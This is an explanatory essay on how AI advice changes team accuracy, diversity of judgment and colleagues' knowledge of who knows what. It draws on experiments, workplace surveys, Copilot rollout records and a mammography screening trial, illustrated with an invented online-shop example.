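Suppose the online shop's AI reviewer judges whether each of 100 invoices is correct and gets 80 right. Ines, working alone, judges 70 correctly. She gets 58 of the 80 the reviewer got right and 12 of the 20 it got wrong. Those 12 are her unique knowledge. She is less accurate than the reviewer, but she could correct more than half of its mistakes.

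Now suppose Ines sees the reviewer's verdict before she decides, and usually follows it. She might then be right about 76 of the 80 invoices the reviewer judged correctly, but only 5 of the other 20. Her total would rise from 70 to 81, while her unique knowledge would fall from 12 to 5.

In experiments by Fügener and colleagues, AI advice made individuals more accurate, but it also made their answers more alike and reduced their unique knowledge. When the researchers simulated groups from the data, those with AI advice were far less effective than those without it.

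Group size matters because a majority vote cancels out mistakes people make separately, but not mistakes they share. The table continues the invented example with groups whose members are each as accurate as Ines and vote on every invoice. It assumes that their mistakes are independent except for the influence of the advice.

| People voting | Correct verdicts without AI advice | Correct verdicts with AI advice |
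|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 81.0 |
| 3 | 78.1 | 82.5 |
| 5 | 83.1 | 82.0 |
| 9 | 89.0 | 81.0 |

One person or a group of three does better with the advice, but a group of five does slightly better without it. Larger groups with advice level off at about the reviewer's own accuracy, because most members repeat its mistakes. Real colleagues share training and blind spots, so the advice would probably start to hurt only in groups larger than five, and it might never hurt a team as small as the shop's.

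Walzner, Fügener and Gupta (2022), in *Managing AI Advice in Crowd Decision-Making*, reached a similar result with a theoretical model. As a crowd grows, the harm from wrong advice increases relative to the benefit from right advice, so they recommend withholding more of the advice from larger crowds. In an image classification experiment, adjusting the advice to the crowd's size made the crowd more accurate.

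Code reviewers don't usually vote, though, and a single objection can be enough to stop a release. If one objection is enough, then with the same figures, three people working without advice would together catch nearly 19 of the AI reviewer's 20 mistakes, compared with about 12 if all three had seen its verdicts. But they would also wrongly dispute about 50 of its 80 correct verdicts, compared with 11 with advice. Whether the advice helps depends on how much work it takes to sort through the objections and how much damage a missed error does.

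Shared advice can make a group's average estimate less accurate even when it brings every member closer to the truth. Suppose four engineers estimate how long a rewrite will take, and the true answer is 100 hours. Their independent estimates are 80, 90, 120 and 130 hours, which average 105. An assistant then suggests 110, and they revise their estimates to 105, 108, 112 and 115. Each engineer is now closer to 100, but their average is 110, so the group's error has doubled from 5 hours to 10.

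The reason is an identity that holds for any set of estimates:

(error of the average)² = average of the individual squared errors − variance of the estimates

Before the advice, this is 450 − 425 = 25. Afterwards it is 114.5 − 14.5 = 100. The individual errors shrank a lot, but the differences between the estimates shrank even more. According to *Metawisdom of the Crowd* (2023), the group improves only if diversity falls more slowly than the average individual error. If the assistant had suggested 101 hours, its advice could easily have helped the group too.

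### Choosing a pilot

Team members' different knowledge is of little use if nobody mentions it. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks, in which members can identify the best choice only if they share what each of them alone knows. In *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025) gave such a task to 215 students in 81 teams. Each team acted as an airline committee choosing which of four pilots to hire. Each member memorized a different sheet of facts about the candidates, and all the facts counted equally.

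| Candidate | On any one member's sheet | On all the sheets together |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma | 3 good points, 3 bad | 7 good points, 3 bad |
| Alpha, Beta or Delta | 4 good points, 2 bad | 4 good points, 6 bad |

Every sheet listed the same good points for the three weaker candidates, but their bad points were divided among the sheets. Anyone who judged only by their own sheet would therefore tend to prefer a weaker candidate to Gamma.

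The researchers compared three ways of distributing the knowledge. Some teams had three people and no AI. Others had three people and a chatbot called Alex, which ran on GPT-3.5 and held all 40 facts. The rest had two people and a version of Alex that held only the third sheet. The researchers told participants that Alex had relevant information, but not how much.

| | No AI | AI with all the facts | AI with one sheet |
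|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that chose Gamma | 28% | 68% | 29% |
| Facts from only one sheet that came up in discussion | 39% | 79% | 58% |
| Teams that followed the AI's recommendation | – | 79% | 41% |

Random guessing would pick Gamma 25% of the time, so the teams without AI gained almost nothing from half an hour of discussion. Groups often fail at such tasks because they bargain over first impressions instead of comparing facts, and because they talk too much about facts that everyone already has. The fully informed AI reduced both problems. Teams that used it drew almost evenly on common and unique facts, and they could settle on Gamma even when no member had favored it at the start.

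Teams with the partly informed AI discussed more facts than all-human teams did, but they still favored the common ones when bringing facts up. Each of the eight teams that chose Gamma had a member who had preferred it before the discussion.

People who worked with this AI questioned it more and trusted it less than people who worked with the fully informed one, yet they asked for its advice more often. They also spent much of the discussion on facts that only Alex held, but this didn't lead them to better choices. Zercher and colleagues think this was because nobody else could confirm those facts, whereas Ines can back Tom up when he mentions a fact that is also on her sheet.

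Teams were right to reject the partly informed AI's recommendation, which was based on only one sheet and favored the wrong candidate. But they made too little use of the AI's facts, which were accurate and which they needed.

The success of the fully informed AI is also weaker evidence that people pooled their knowledge than it looks. The AI recommended Gamma, the correct candidate, and about four in five teams followed its recommendation. A team that always obeyed it would have been right every time, so discussion among the people led some teams away from the correct answer. Adding a group whose AI had all the facts but recommended the wrong candidate would show how much people were weighing the evidence and how much they were deferring to the AI.

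An assistant that can search all of the shop's records is much like the fully informed Alex. If the records lack something relevant, such as the tax rule announced only by phone, it is more like the partly informed Alex, and Ines may not notice the change. It would help if the assistant listed what it had consulted and asked each person what was missing. Current models can do this far better than GPT-3.5 could, but they still can't retrieve information that nobody wrote down.

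### Product ideas at Procter & Gamble

*The Cybernetic Teammate* studied people with real expertise to lose, unlike students who have just memorized a sheet of facts. Its participants were 791 experienced professionals at Procter & Gamble, who spent a day in 2024 working on real product problems from their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without an AI tool built on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development (R&D) and one from the commercial side. Expert evaluators then scored the proposals without knowing who had produced them or how.

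Compared with individuals without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37 higher and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. One person with AI therefore did about as well as two people without it. Adding AI to a pair raised its average score by about 0.15 standard deviations, a difference that could be due to chance.

A human partner may still have helped produce the best work. About 15% of proposals from pairs with AI ranked in the top tenth, compared with about 8% from individuals with AI. The evidence for this difference is suggestive (p = 0.06).

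The AI also removed a difference between the two professions among people working alone. Without it, R&D people tended to propose technical solutions, and commercial people tended to propose commercial ones. Pairs' proposals were also more balanced with AI. Without it, they clustered at the technical or the commercial end, probably depending on which partner had more influence.

One interpretation is that each person could handle a wider range of topics, which would give a team more of the overlapping knowledge that helps people catch each other's mistakes.

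The other reading is that the team had become less specialized. When two people rely on the same model to understand each other's fields, their contributions differ less and each has less reason to find out what the other knows. If the model is wrong about the market, both proposals could contain the same error.

The experiment can't settle which reading is right, because it measured how balanced the proposals were, not how balanced the participants' own thinking was. Many participants kept more than 75% of the AI's sentences in their final text, so the balance may have come largely from the model. One day is also too short for anyone to lose their professional expertise. Asking the same people to work without AI a few months later would show whether the R&D staff had learned to think commercially or had only done so with the AI's help.

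The experiment measured the quality of ideas rather than the number of errors caught. The step most like checking was when participants chose the best of their own five ideas. Pairs without AI chose the evaluators' top-rated idea about half the time, compared with about 37% for people with AI and 20% for random choice. By a rough calculation, the gap between the two groups is a little over two standard errors, so it is probably real but could be much smaller than it looks.

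The researchers suggest that the AI may have flattered people's first ideas, or that people understood ideas less deeply when they had developed them with AI. They also point out that participants may not have used the AI for this step. The AI users still ended up with better ideas because their whole set of five was better. That can make up for the problem with product ideas, where one good proposal is enough, but it wouldn't help a reviewer who has to give the right verdict on every invoice.

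### Doctors and models with different mistakes

Medical diagnosis provides the best evidence that AI can add knowledge to a group instead of making its members more alike. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) found in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* that combinations of doctors and language models outperformed both groups of doctors and groups of models. The combinations did better because doctors and models made different kinds of errors, so each could make up for some of the other's.

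The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study that compared medical professionals with five leading AI models on more than 2,100 short case descriptions with known diagnoses. The researchers analyzed over 40,000 diagnoses. Mixed groups of professionals and models had the greatest advantage on open-ended questions with many possible answers.

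On a yes-or-no question, two sources that are both wrong have to give the same answer, so their agreement looks like confirmation. When there are hundreds of possible diagnoses, two sources with different weaknesses will rarely settle on the same wrong one, so if a doctor and a model name the same rare disease, they are probably right.

In research described by the Max Planck Institute for Neurobiology of Behavior, adding human judgments to those of machines improved accuracy in recognizing objects, even though the machines did better on average. The institute says such gains require that people and machines make different mistakes, and that both be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong.

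The second condition allows a group to decide whom to believe in each case. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, developed a general method for combining predictions and confidence from people and machines. A simple version shows why confidence matters. Suppose that the AI reviewer is 70% sure an invoice is correct and Ines is 90% sure it is wrong. If their judgments are independent, both kinds of invoice are equally common, and both state their confidence accurately, the odds that it is wrong are

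(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.3 / 0.7) ≈ 3.9 to 1

which is a probability of about 79%. But if Ines says "90% sure" about everything and is right only 60% of the time, her real odds are 1.5 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. The invoice is then more likely to be correct, with a probability of about 61%. Her knowledge is useful to the team only if the others can tell when she has it, which is a finer-grained version of knowing who knows what.

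Science of Intelligence's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* explains that Zöller and colleagues simulated their groups. They combined existing diagnoses by calculation, so no doctor was swayed by a model's answer. Their result is therefore compatible with that of Fügener and colleagues. Doctors knew things that the models did not, and the calculation preserved that knowledge, whereas people who see AI advice before they answer may lose some of it. The diagnostic results show what a hospital could gain from combining separate opinions, but not what it will gain from giving its doctors a chatbot. They also come from written cases, in which somebody has already decided which symptoms to mention.

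### Different models with the same mistakes

If different mistakes are so valuable, the shop might buy a second AI reviewer from another company to get them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how often models make the same mistakes, covering more than 350 models. On one set of benchmark questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers would agree only a third of the time.

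Models from the same company or with the same architecture tended to share more errors. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and architectures differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable.

The 60% figure measures how often the models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong, not how often they failed on the same questions. Some wrong options are also tempting enough that people might choose them too. The figure comes from multiple-choice tests of models since surpassed by newer ones, so it may not hold for today's assistants reviewing code. Still, it is a good reason to measure how much two models' errors overlap before counting them as independent checkers.

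The overlap can matter more than accuracy. If two checkers miss different shares of the errors, q₁ and q₂, the formula for the share that both miss becomes (with r again the correlation between their misses)

q₁q₂ + r·√(q₁(1 − q₁)·q₂(1 − q₂))

Suppose the shop's AI reviewer misses 10% of errors. If a second model also misses 10%, and its misses have a correlation of 0.6 with the reviewer's, 6.4% of errors get past both. Ines misses 30% when she works alone, but if her misses have a correlation of only 0.1 with the reviewer's, just 4.4% get past both her and the reviewer. She is therefore the better second checker, even though she is three times as likely as the second model to miss an error.

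She is the better choice only while she thinks differently from the reviewer. If reading the reviewer's comments first raises the correlation between their misses above about 0.25, and her own miss rate stays the same, the second model becomes the better choice. These correlations are invented, but a company could measure its own by planting errors and recording which ones each person and model misses.

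Better models also leave fewer errors for anyone else to catch. If the reviewer missed only 2% of errors, even a perfect second checker could raise the share caught by no more than two percentage points. Whether that is worth a person's time depends on how much harm the remaining errors would do.

### Keeping the second opinion separate

Having people make up their own minds before they consult the AI may not be a sufficient precaution. In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026), people who used AI to check a guess they had already made had an average error score of 31.7, compared with 14.7 for people who forecast without AI and 5.5 for the AI alone.

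There were only nine such people, and the plausible range for their average runs from about 21 to 43. If they chose this way of working themselves, they may also have been weaker forecasters to begin with. But the method could still fail, because someone who has made an independent first guess can ask the AI for reasons to believe it, dismiss good objections and come away more certain, with a final answer that is no longer independent.

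It seems safer to collect the person's and the AI's judgments separately and combine them by a fixed rule. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared this with the usual practice of showing people the AI's advice and letting them decide, and found the fixed rule more accurate in all ten datasets. A fixed rule doesn't require people to tell an AI's good advice from its bad advice, which they often do poorly.

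In the shop, Ines and the AI reviewer could each judge the 100 invoices without seeing the other's verdicts. They would both be right about 58, both be wrong about 8, and disagree about the other 34. Priya, who now knows billing best, would look only at those 34, without knowing who gave which verdict. If she settles 80% of them correctly, the shop gets about 85 of the 100 right, compared with 80 for the reviewer alone and 81 for Ines with its advice. To do better than Ines with the advice, Priya has to settle more than about 68% of the disputed invoices correctly, and those are likely to be hard ones.

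Adding more AI advisers is not always a reliable way to get a second opinion. In *More Isn't Always Better*, a 2026 experiment, people made more accurate decisions with three AI advisers than with one, but five brought no further improvement. When the advisers all agreed, people mostly followed them. When one dissented, people were more willing to keep or reconsider their own view and became more accurate. A three-to-two split mainly caused hesitation and confusion.

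People readily follow a unanimous panel, which is a problem if the models on it share their errors. Five assistants that learned from much the same text may agree on a tax rule because it is right or because the same outdated explanation appears all over the internet, and Ines can't tell which. An AI's verdict adds an independent check when it rests on different evidence or comes from a system with different weaknesses, and when the person working with it has reached their own verdict without seeing the AI's. Even then, Priya never sees the eight invoices that Ines and the reviewer both got wrong, because nobody disagreed about them.

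## Surveys, interviews and activity records from workplaces

In the experiments on AI advice, people usually worked with the AI for a day at most. Employees have now used assistants alongside the same colleagues for months or years. If theorists are right, that should be long enough for people to start asking each other fewer questions and losing track of who knows what. Many employees say they ask each other less. But records of their emails and meetings don't show them withdrawing from colleagues in general, and some show more contact than before.

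### What workers report

BetterUp Labs and the Stanford Social Media Lab surveyed just over 1,000 full-time US desk workers in more than 20 industries. *Harvard Business Review* published the results in October 2026. SmarterArticles' *AI at Work* (2026) gives the main figures:

- 83% said AI takes the place of a teammate when they need quick information.
- 37% said the same of a routine conversation or check-in.
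- 20% said they habitually go to AI rather than to colleagues.
- 49% said teammates come to them less often because those teammates go to AI first.

49% can notice a change when only 20% have the habit because one person who stops asking affects several colleagues. If each worker used to get questions from three people, each with a 20% chance of having switched to AI, the chance that at least one of the three has switched is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%.

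The reason respondents gave is also partly a guess. In the online shop, Marta can tell that Ines asks her fewer questions than before, but not whether Ines now asks the assistant, asks Priya or has stopped working on billing.

Workers who turned to AI instead of a teammate more often also reported less trust and poorer coordination in their teams. *AI can weaken relationships between people* (Werdmuller, 2026) puts the drop at 20% or more. But the figure seems to come from comparing different people, not from following the same people as they took up AI, so low trust could instead lead people to use AI. For example, a worker whose teammate gives her an answer that is two years out of date may trust him less and, with fairly good reason, ask the assistant next time.

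Daily AI users were also more likely than infrequent users to call their team highly specialized (71% against 56%). According to SmarterArticles, the researchers consider this a false impression created by working with a tool that seems to have every answer. But daily users might work in fields where teams really are specialized. If the researchers are right, an assistant could raise a team's specialization score on questionnaires like Lewis's even while teammates knew less about each other.

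BetterUp sells a workplace platform that it says turns spending on AI into better performance, so it could benefit when employers worry about how their staff use AI. The survey is still worth considering, but similar results from organizations with nothing to sell would be more convincing.

Other surveys have mixed results. Cisco found that its most active AI users trusted their teams less than occasional users did, according to *AI Is Making the Workplace More Productive — and Less Social* (2026). *Why AI-Empowered Teams Cooperate Less* cites a 2025 survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne of about 48,000 people in 47 countries, in which half of employees said they use AI instead of collaborating with colleagues, though the figure doesn't show how often. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) describes Gallup's finding that frequent users spend less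 time searching and writing, while most see no change in how much they collaborate. Someone who asks colleagues slightly fewer quick questions each day could easily report no change.

The reasons people give for choosing AI also suggest that some questions to an assistant would not otherwise have gone to a colleague. In a Microsoft survey of 31,000 workers, cited by SmarterArticles, the most common reason for using AI instead of a colleague was its round-the-clock availability (42%), ahead of its speed and quality (30%). If Tom had a sales tax question at midnight and no assistant to ask, he might guess the answer rather than ask a colleague.

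### What people say in interviews

In December 2025, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published a study of its own engineers based on 53 interviews and a survey of 132 engineers. The engineers often took questions to Claude instead of their peers, which left fewer opportunities for mentoring and collaboration, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*.

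Anthropic sells Claude, so it had little reason to exaggerate this drawback. But its engineers help build Claude and probably use it more than most people do. Their experience may show what other workplaces will be like in a few years, or only how enthusiasts behave.

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 other businesses that use Claude. Layoffs were rare, according to the interviewees, but businesses were hiring fewer people, and they often got the most out of AI when they changed who did which job. Both changes could affect how well team members know who knows what, since new hires ask a lot of basic questions and a reorganization makes old beliefs about colleagues wrong. But with roughly one interview per business, the study can't show whether either effect occurred within any particular team.

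For *A Preliminary Study on the Impact of AI*, Ribeiro, Gama and Jackson (2026) interviewed 13 software professionals at four companies. Interviewees said they increasingly consulted AI instead of colleagues, which weakened peer learning and mentoring. An intern saw a benefit in this, because more experienced people spent less time and energy on basic questions, and an engineer said that greater autonomy removed bottlenecks. But a test team lead had noticed that only one or two people now took part in discussions.

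Some of these teams had also begun to use AI together, by bringing it into group discussions or writing prompts jointly. This could preserve much of what a team loses when its members consult AI privately. If Tom and Priya question the assistant about a tax rule together, Tom sees which answers Priya doubts and learns how well she knows billing.

Ribeiro and colleagues also describe earlier research by Salomon and others, who found that developers ask AI first and save complex decisions and questions about context for their colleagues. That sounds sensible if people can tell which kind of question they have. Ines might have taken the early rounding for a general programming question, when the answer depended on how the shop's billing system worked. An assistant without access to that system could have correctly told her that rounding each line is common practice, but that wouldn't have helped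 her.

Beginners are the least able to judge whether an assistant's answer is right. Guizani, Subasinghage and colleagues (2026), in *At What Cost?*, point out that developers mostly seek help when they lack knowledge, including the knowledge needed to judge the answer. An experienced colleague may notice that a beginner has asked the wrong question. An assistant may detect this too, and current ones do so much better than earlier ones, but it often has only the information the beginner provided.

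Meske and colleagues interviewed 14 knowledge workers, 11 of whom used AI daily or almost daily. Over time, they had built up a fairly detailed idea of what it was good for, such as improving the wording of a text whose content they had already checked. They also said that the AI kept no lasting record of what they knew, whereas a colleague who can't answer a question usually suggests someone who can, and remembers who asked.

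These interviews cannot show how common the changes are. Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, first recruited people through their own professional networks, and Meske and colleagues deliberately chose regular users. People may also notice a missing conversation more easily than a new one, especially if they have read articles about AI making work lonelier.

### Would you still ask a colleague?

Surveys can't show whether using AI changes how readily people ask colleagues for help, or whether the people who use AI already differed in this. Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026) therefore varied the AI use themselves in *AI-Induced Social Erosion*. They gave 248 knowledge workers about ten short descriptions of work situations each and asked how likely they would be to seek help from a colleague afterwards. The descriptions varied in the task, whether the worker had used AI, and how they had used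 it.

People were less inclined to ask a colleague after imagining work with AI than after imagining the same kind of work without it. The difference was largest for brainstorming, and it was larger among non-managers than managers. The researchers controlled which situations involved AI, so the difference can't simply reflect AI users being less sociable.

It may still not reflect what people do at work. Participants might have guessed what the researchers expected, and it is easier to say you would skip a conversation than to avoid a colleague who sits opposite you. An imagined task also leaves out what happens when the AI's answer fails. Chow and colleagues cite other research in which people who used AI often were lonelier but also felt a greater need for company, which led them to help their colleagues more.

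People were more willing to ask for help when the imagined AI use was visible to colleagues in a shared workspace than when it was private. This supports distinguishing a private assistant from an AI teammate whose exchanges everyone can read.

But making all AI use visible could backfire. Chow and colleagues describe research by the software company Atlassian in which employees were less willing to recommend a colleague who admitted using AI, even when the work was equally good. If the shop's engineers fear this, they may ask the AI privately or not at all.

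### More AI and more consultation

Annunziata and colleagues surveyed 152 software professionals and found that AI use was associated with more peer consultation on matters of expertise. They had expected AI to threaten consultation between developers. Developers who consulted each other more also reported fewer "community smells", the researchers' term for recurring signs of poor teamwork, such as knowledge that only one or two developers hold.

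Developers who used AI more interacted about as often to coordinate their work as those who used it less, but they reported better communication. AI use was therefore not associated with more interaction of every kind.

One explanation is that an assistant helps people ask better questions. After the AI explains how discounts and taxes usually interact, Tom may know enough to ask Marta about the shop's unusual case. Another explanation is that some people are keen to learn and consult both colleagues and AI, which would produce the same result even if AI had no effect on anyone.

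The survey can't establish which explanation is right, because respondents answered only once and all of them already used AI. The same people also reported their AI use, their consultations and their team's problems, which can make the links between these look stronger than they are. Annunziata and colleagues attribute the benefit to a discerning use of AI, so it might not appear in a company that buys everyone a license but offers no guidance.

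The INSEAD working paper *GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks* provides better evidence that consultation increases. It describes a field experiment and two ways AI might bring colleagues together. AI can automate some of an employee's work, which frees time for collaboration, and it can make the employee more knowledgeable, which gives colleagues more reason to consult them.

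HCL Review's *Grounded GenAI Rewires Work* (2026) summarizes what appears to be the same experiment, with 316 employees in 42 teams. Employees who received an AI that drew on the firm's own knowledge became more central in the networks through which colleagues worked together and shared knowledge. Specialists became more sought after, while generalists gained more in productivity.

This is almost the opposite of what the erosion account predicts, since people should consult specialists less if an assistant replaces them. Because the researchers assigned the AI at random, the result is also stronger evidence of cause and effect than an association in a survey. An assistant with access to the company's documents might remind people that a specialist exists, or help them understand a problem well enough to see that they need one.

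But being asked often doesn't prove that someone is the right person to ask. After Marta moved to the warehouse system, many colleagues who remembered her old job could still have asked her about billing. To show that the directory improved, researchers would have to check whether questions went to the people who could answer them best.

### The Copilot rollout

*The Effects of Generative AI on Collaboration and Social Networks* (Rizzo, 2026) is the largest study to find more collaboration. It followed more than 12,000 knowledge workers for 13 months while their organization introduced Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, in stages. The data came from automatic records of their behavior, so the results don't depend on workers' own reports.

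Rizzo used two designs to avoid two sources of error. Simply comparing users with non-users would be misleading, since people with many meetings may be the first to want an assistant that summarizes them. If everyone were compared before and after the assistant was introduced, the effects of a busy season could be attributed to AI.

The first, a staggered difference-in-differences design, compares changes in one group with changes in another. Suppose people who get Copilot in March go from 10 hours of collaboration a week to 12, while people who won't get it until June go from 10 to 11 over the same months. The second group's increase suggests that the first group would have gained one hour without Copilot, so the estimated effect is one hour. A staged rollout lets the researcher repeat the comparison each time another group gets access.

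This comparison works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without Copilot. If managers gave Copilot first to departments about to start a big joint project, the project's meetings would look like an effect of AI.

The second design accounts for the difference between having Copilot and using it. It uses fixed effects, meaning it compares each worker with themselves at other times. This removes lasting differences between workers, such as how sociable they are. But a worker may still use Copilot most in weeks that are full of meetings for reasons unrelated to Copilot.

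Separating the two requires an instrument, something that changes how much people use Copilot but doesn't affect their collaboration in any other way. In a staged rollout, the obvious candidate is the date each person gets access. If access raises average collaboration by half an hour a week, and half the people with access use Copilot, the estimated effect on those who use it is 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1 hour a week.

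This calculation goes wrong if the rollout affected collaboration directly. For example, new users might attend training sessions or work out with colleagues how to use the assistant. If the rollout date was the instrument, both designs also depend on the same schedule, so a problem with it could bias both results. Their agreement is reassuring, but less so than agreement between two separate studies.

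Rizzo estimates that Copilot increased collaboration time across communication channels. Users also interacted with more colleagues, and their networks became less clustered, meaning fewer of a person's contacts were in touch with each other. But users also concentrated more of their collaboration on colleagues they already had a strong history with.

More contacts and more concentration may sound contradictory, but a made-up example shows how both can happen:

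| Ines's week | Before Copilot | With Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Hours with two close colleagues | 6 | 8 |
| Hours with everyone else | 4 | 4 |
| Number of other colleagues | 4 | 8 |
| Share of time with close colleagues | 60% | 67% |

Ines now deals with ten people instead of six, but she spends only half an hour with each of the less familiar ones, down from an hour. This could improve her directory, because she may learn even from a short conversation that Priya has taken over billing. But the directory could also become out of date if Ines takes all her serious questions to people she has trusted for years, such as Olek.

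Records like these can show when a network breaks up. *Why AI-Empowered Teams Cooperate Less* cites a study of 61,182 Microsoft employees who switched to remote work during the pandemic. Their networks became more siloed, and the time they spent collaborating across groups fell by about a quarter. The article argues that AI is now amplifying this pattern. Rizzo found that networks became less clustered, which is evidence against this claim, at least in one organization over about a year.

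### Emails, meetings and documents

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a six-month experiment with 6,000 workers in several industries. Half were chosen at random to have access to an assistant built into their email, document and meeting software, which avoided bias in who got the tool first.

Workers who used the assistant spent three fewer hours on email each week, a 25% reduction. Among everyone offered it, including those who never used it, the average reduction was 1.4 hours. Most other changes were also ones people could make on their own, such as finishing documents sooner, while habits that colleagues had to change together changed little.

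People can spend less time on email without having less contact with each other. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* found no clear change in the number of email threads people replied to, and a rise of about 5% in recurring meetings. People seem to have mostly dealt with the same conversations faster. However, the experiment covered the assistant's first year, and a tool that mainly drafts and summarizes email replaces less of the help people get from expert colleagues than one that can find a rounding mistake itself.

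*Adoption of Generative AI in the Workplace* (Counts, 2026), a newer analysis of Microsoft 365 records, covers people at several large international companies who used an AI system more than 100 times in 20 weeks, or about once per working day. Their individual work, measured by actions in programs such as Word, rose by 21.2%, and their communication actions rose by 7.1%.

People therefore communicated more, but communication made up a smaller share of their work. If the two kinds of action had been equally common beforehand, communication's share would have fallen from 50% to about 47%. This is reassuring about how much colleagues deal with each other, but perhaps not about the balance between solitary and shared work.

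Counts show that people spent less effort reading and organizing email, but who knows what depends more on which messages they read than on these totals. Olek learned how the billing system rounds by reading an exchange between Ines and Marta that didn't involve him. If he lets an assistant sort his messages, he may answer everything addressed to him and still miss such exchanges. But a good summary might bring to his attention ones he would otherwise have deleted unread.

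This analysis also used a difference-in-differences design, but people chose how much to use the AI. Someone who starts a demanding project may write more, send more messages and use AI more, so the 7.1% might overstate the AI's effect. Dillon and colleagues' random assignment is a better guide to cause and effect, though their results describe an older tool.

### Fewer questions, more time together

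The surveys and the activity records measure different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. Suppose Ines used to ask colleagues 20 quick questions a week, at three minutes each, and spent another five hours in longer discussions. With an assistant, she asks eight quick questions and spends six hours in discussions. She asks 60% fewer quick questions, but her total time with colleagues has risen from 6 hours to 6 hours 24 minutes. She could truthfully tell BetterUp that she goes to AI first, and Rizzo's data would show her collaborating more.

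The survey figure on being asked less often also leaves out people who are asked more. Suppose everybody in a team of ten gets ten questions a week, 100 in all. After the team starts using an assistant, five people get six questions each, three still get ten, and two specialists get 20. Half of the team now gets fewer questions, although the total is still 100. This pattern would fit both BetterUp's 49% and the INSEAD experiment's finding about specialists. It would also explain why a manager at a building materials company, as SmarterArticles recounts, said that people "just ask Copilot" and wondered what his point was.

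This explains only some of the conflict. Dillon and colleagues found that people spent less time on email, while Rizzo found more collaboration time across channels. The later version of the tool may have had a different effect, or the rollout may have created meetings. If AI use does reduce trust, as BetterUp's researchers suspect, extra hours together have not prevented it. The randomized and quasi-experimental studies deserve more weight on whether people spend less time with colleagues, and they suggest that, so far, most don't. They provide much less evidence on whether people ask fewer small questions, but workers' own reports on that are consistent enough to believe.

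The effect on a team's directory depends on what people used to learn from the questions they no longer ask. An hour spent discussing a difficult invoice reveals much more about Marta than a question about the syntax of a programming language. But people take small questions to many different colleagues, and often find out that way that someone has changed jobs. If Ines swaps 12 of these questions for an extra hour with close colleagues, she might know a few people better and the rest of the company less well.

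None of these studies compared people's beliefs about who knows what with what their colleagues actually knew. Austin made this comparison at the sporting goods company before AI assistants existed, so it can be done in an ordinary workplace. A company planning a staged rollout of an AI assistant could ask each employee whom they would consult about five or six topics, repeat the questions every few months, and check the answers against their colleagues' current work.

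None of the studies counted the errors that colleagues caught, either, and time spent together is a poor substitute. Rizzo suggests that collaboration may increase because someone has to interpret and verify what an AI produces, but a calendar doesn't show whether people spent an hour finding a mistake in an AI's draft or deciphering a careless draft. Similarly, in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used records of software work at 718 firms and found that code reviews took longer and drew more comments after firms adopted AI agents, which may not mean that reviewers caught more errors.

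## Second checks after automation in breast screening, software review and the cockpit

Some jobs require a second person to check the work. In much of Europe, two radiologists read each mammogram. In most software companies, a colleague reads a programmer's changes before release, and on airliners two pilots watch each other fly. Automation has taken over part of the second person's job in breast screening and software, and aircraft manufacturers want it to do the same in the cockpit on long flights. Researchers in breast screening counted the errors that got through. In software they have mostly counted how much checking people do, and in aviation they asked what a pilot would lose by flying alone. None of these researchers tested whether colleagues still knew who knew what.

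### Choosing which mammograms get a second reader

Double reading takes a lot of radiologists' time, and many countries have too few radiologists. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether a Swedish screening program could drop most second readings. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, the system scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Only 7.2% scored 10, so more than nine in ten women in this group had one human reader instead of two.

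Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the system also marked suspicious spots on the image, but these marks were hidden at first, and radiologists were told to turn them on only at the end of their own reading. Radiologists in both groups could send a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decided together whether to recall the woman for more tests.

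Interval cancers are cancers found between two screenings, or within two years of a woman's last one. They are the trial's closest equivalent to uncaught errors. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) followed the women for long enough to count these cancers and reported them in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
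|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 (1.5%) | 765 (1.4%) |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists with AI found 29% more cancers (plausible range 9% to 51%) with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The 44% is a reduction in the number of readings, so the share of time saved would be smaller if each reading took longer with AI.

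The result for interval cancers is good but less striking. The rate was 12% lower in the AI group, but the true difference could be anything from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to call AI-supported reading "non-inferior" if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, which they narrowly did. AI-supported reading is therefore unlikely to let many more cancers through, but the result doesn't show that it lets fewer through. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, also describes the reduction as nonsignificant.

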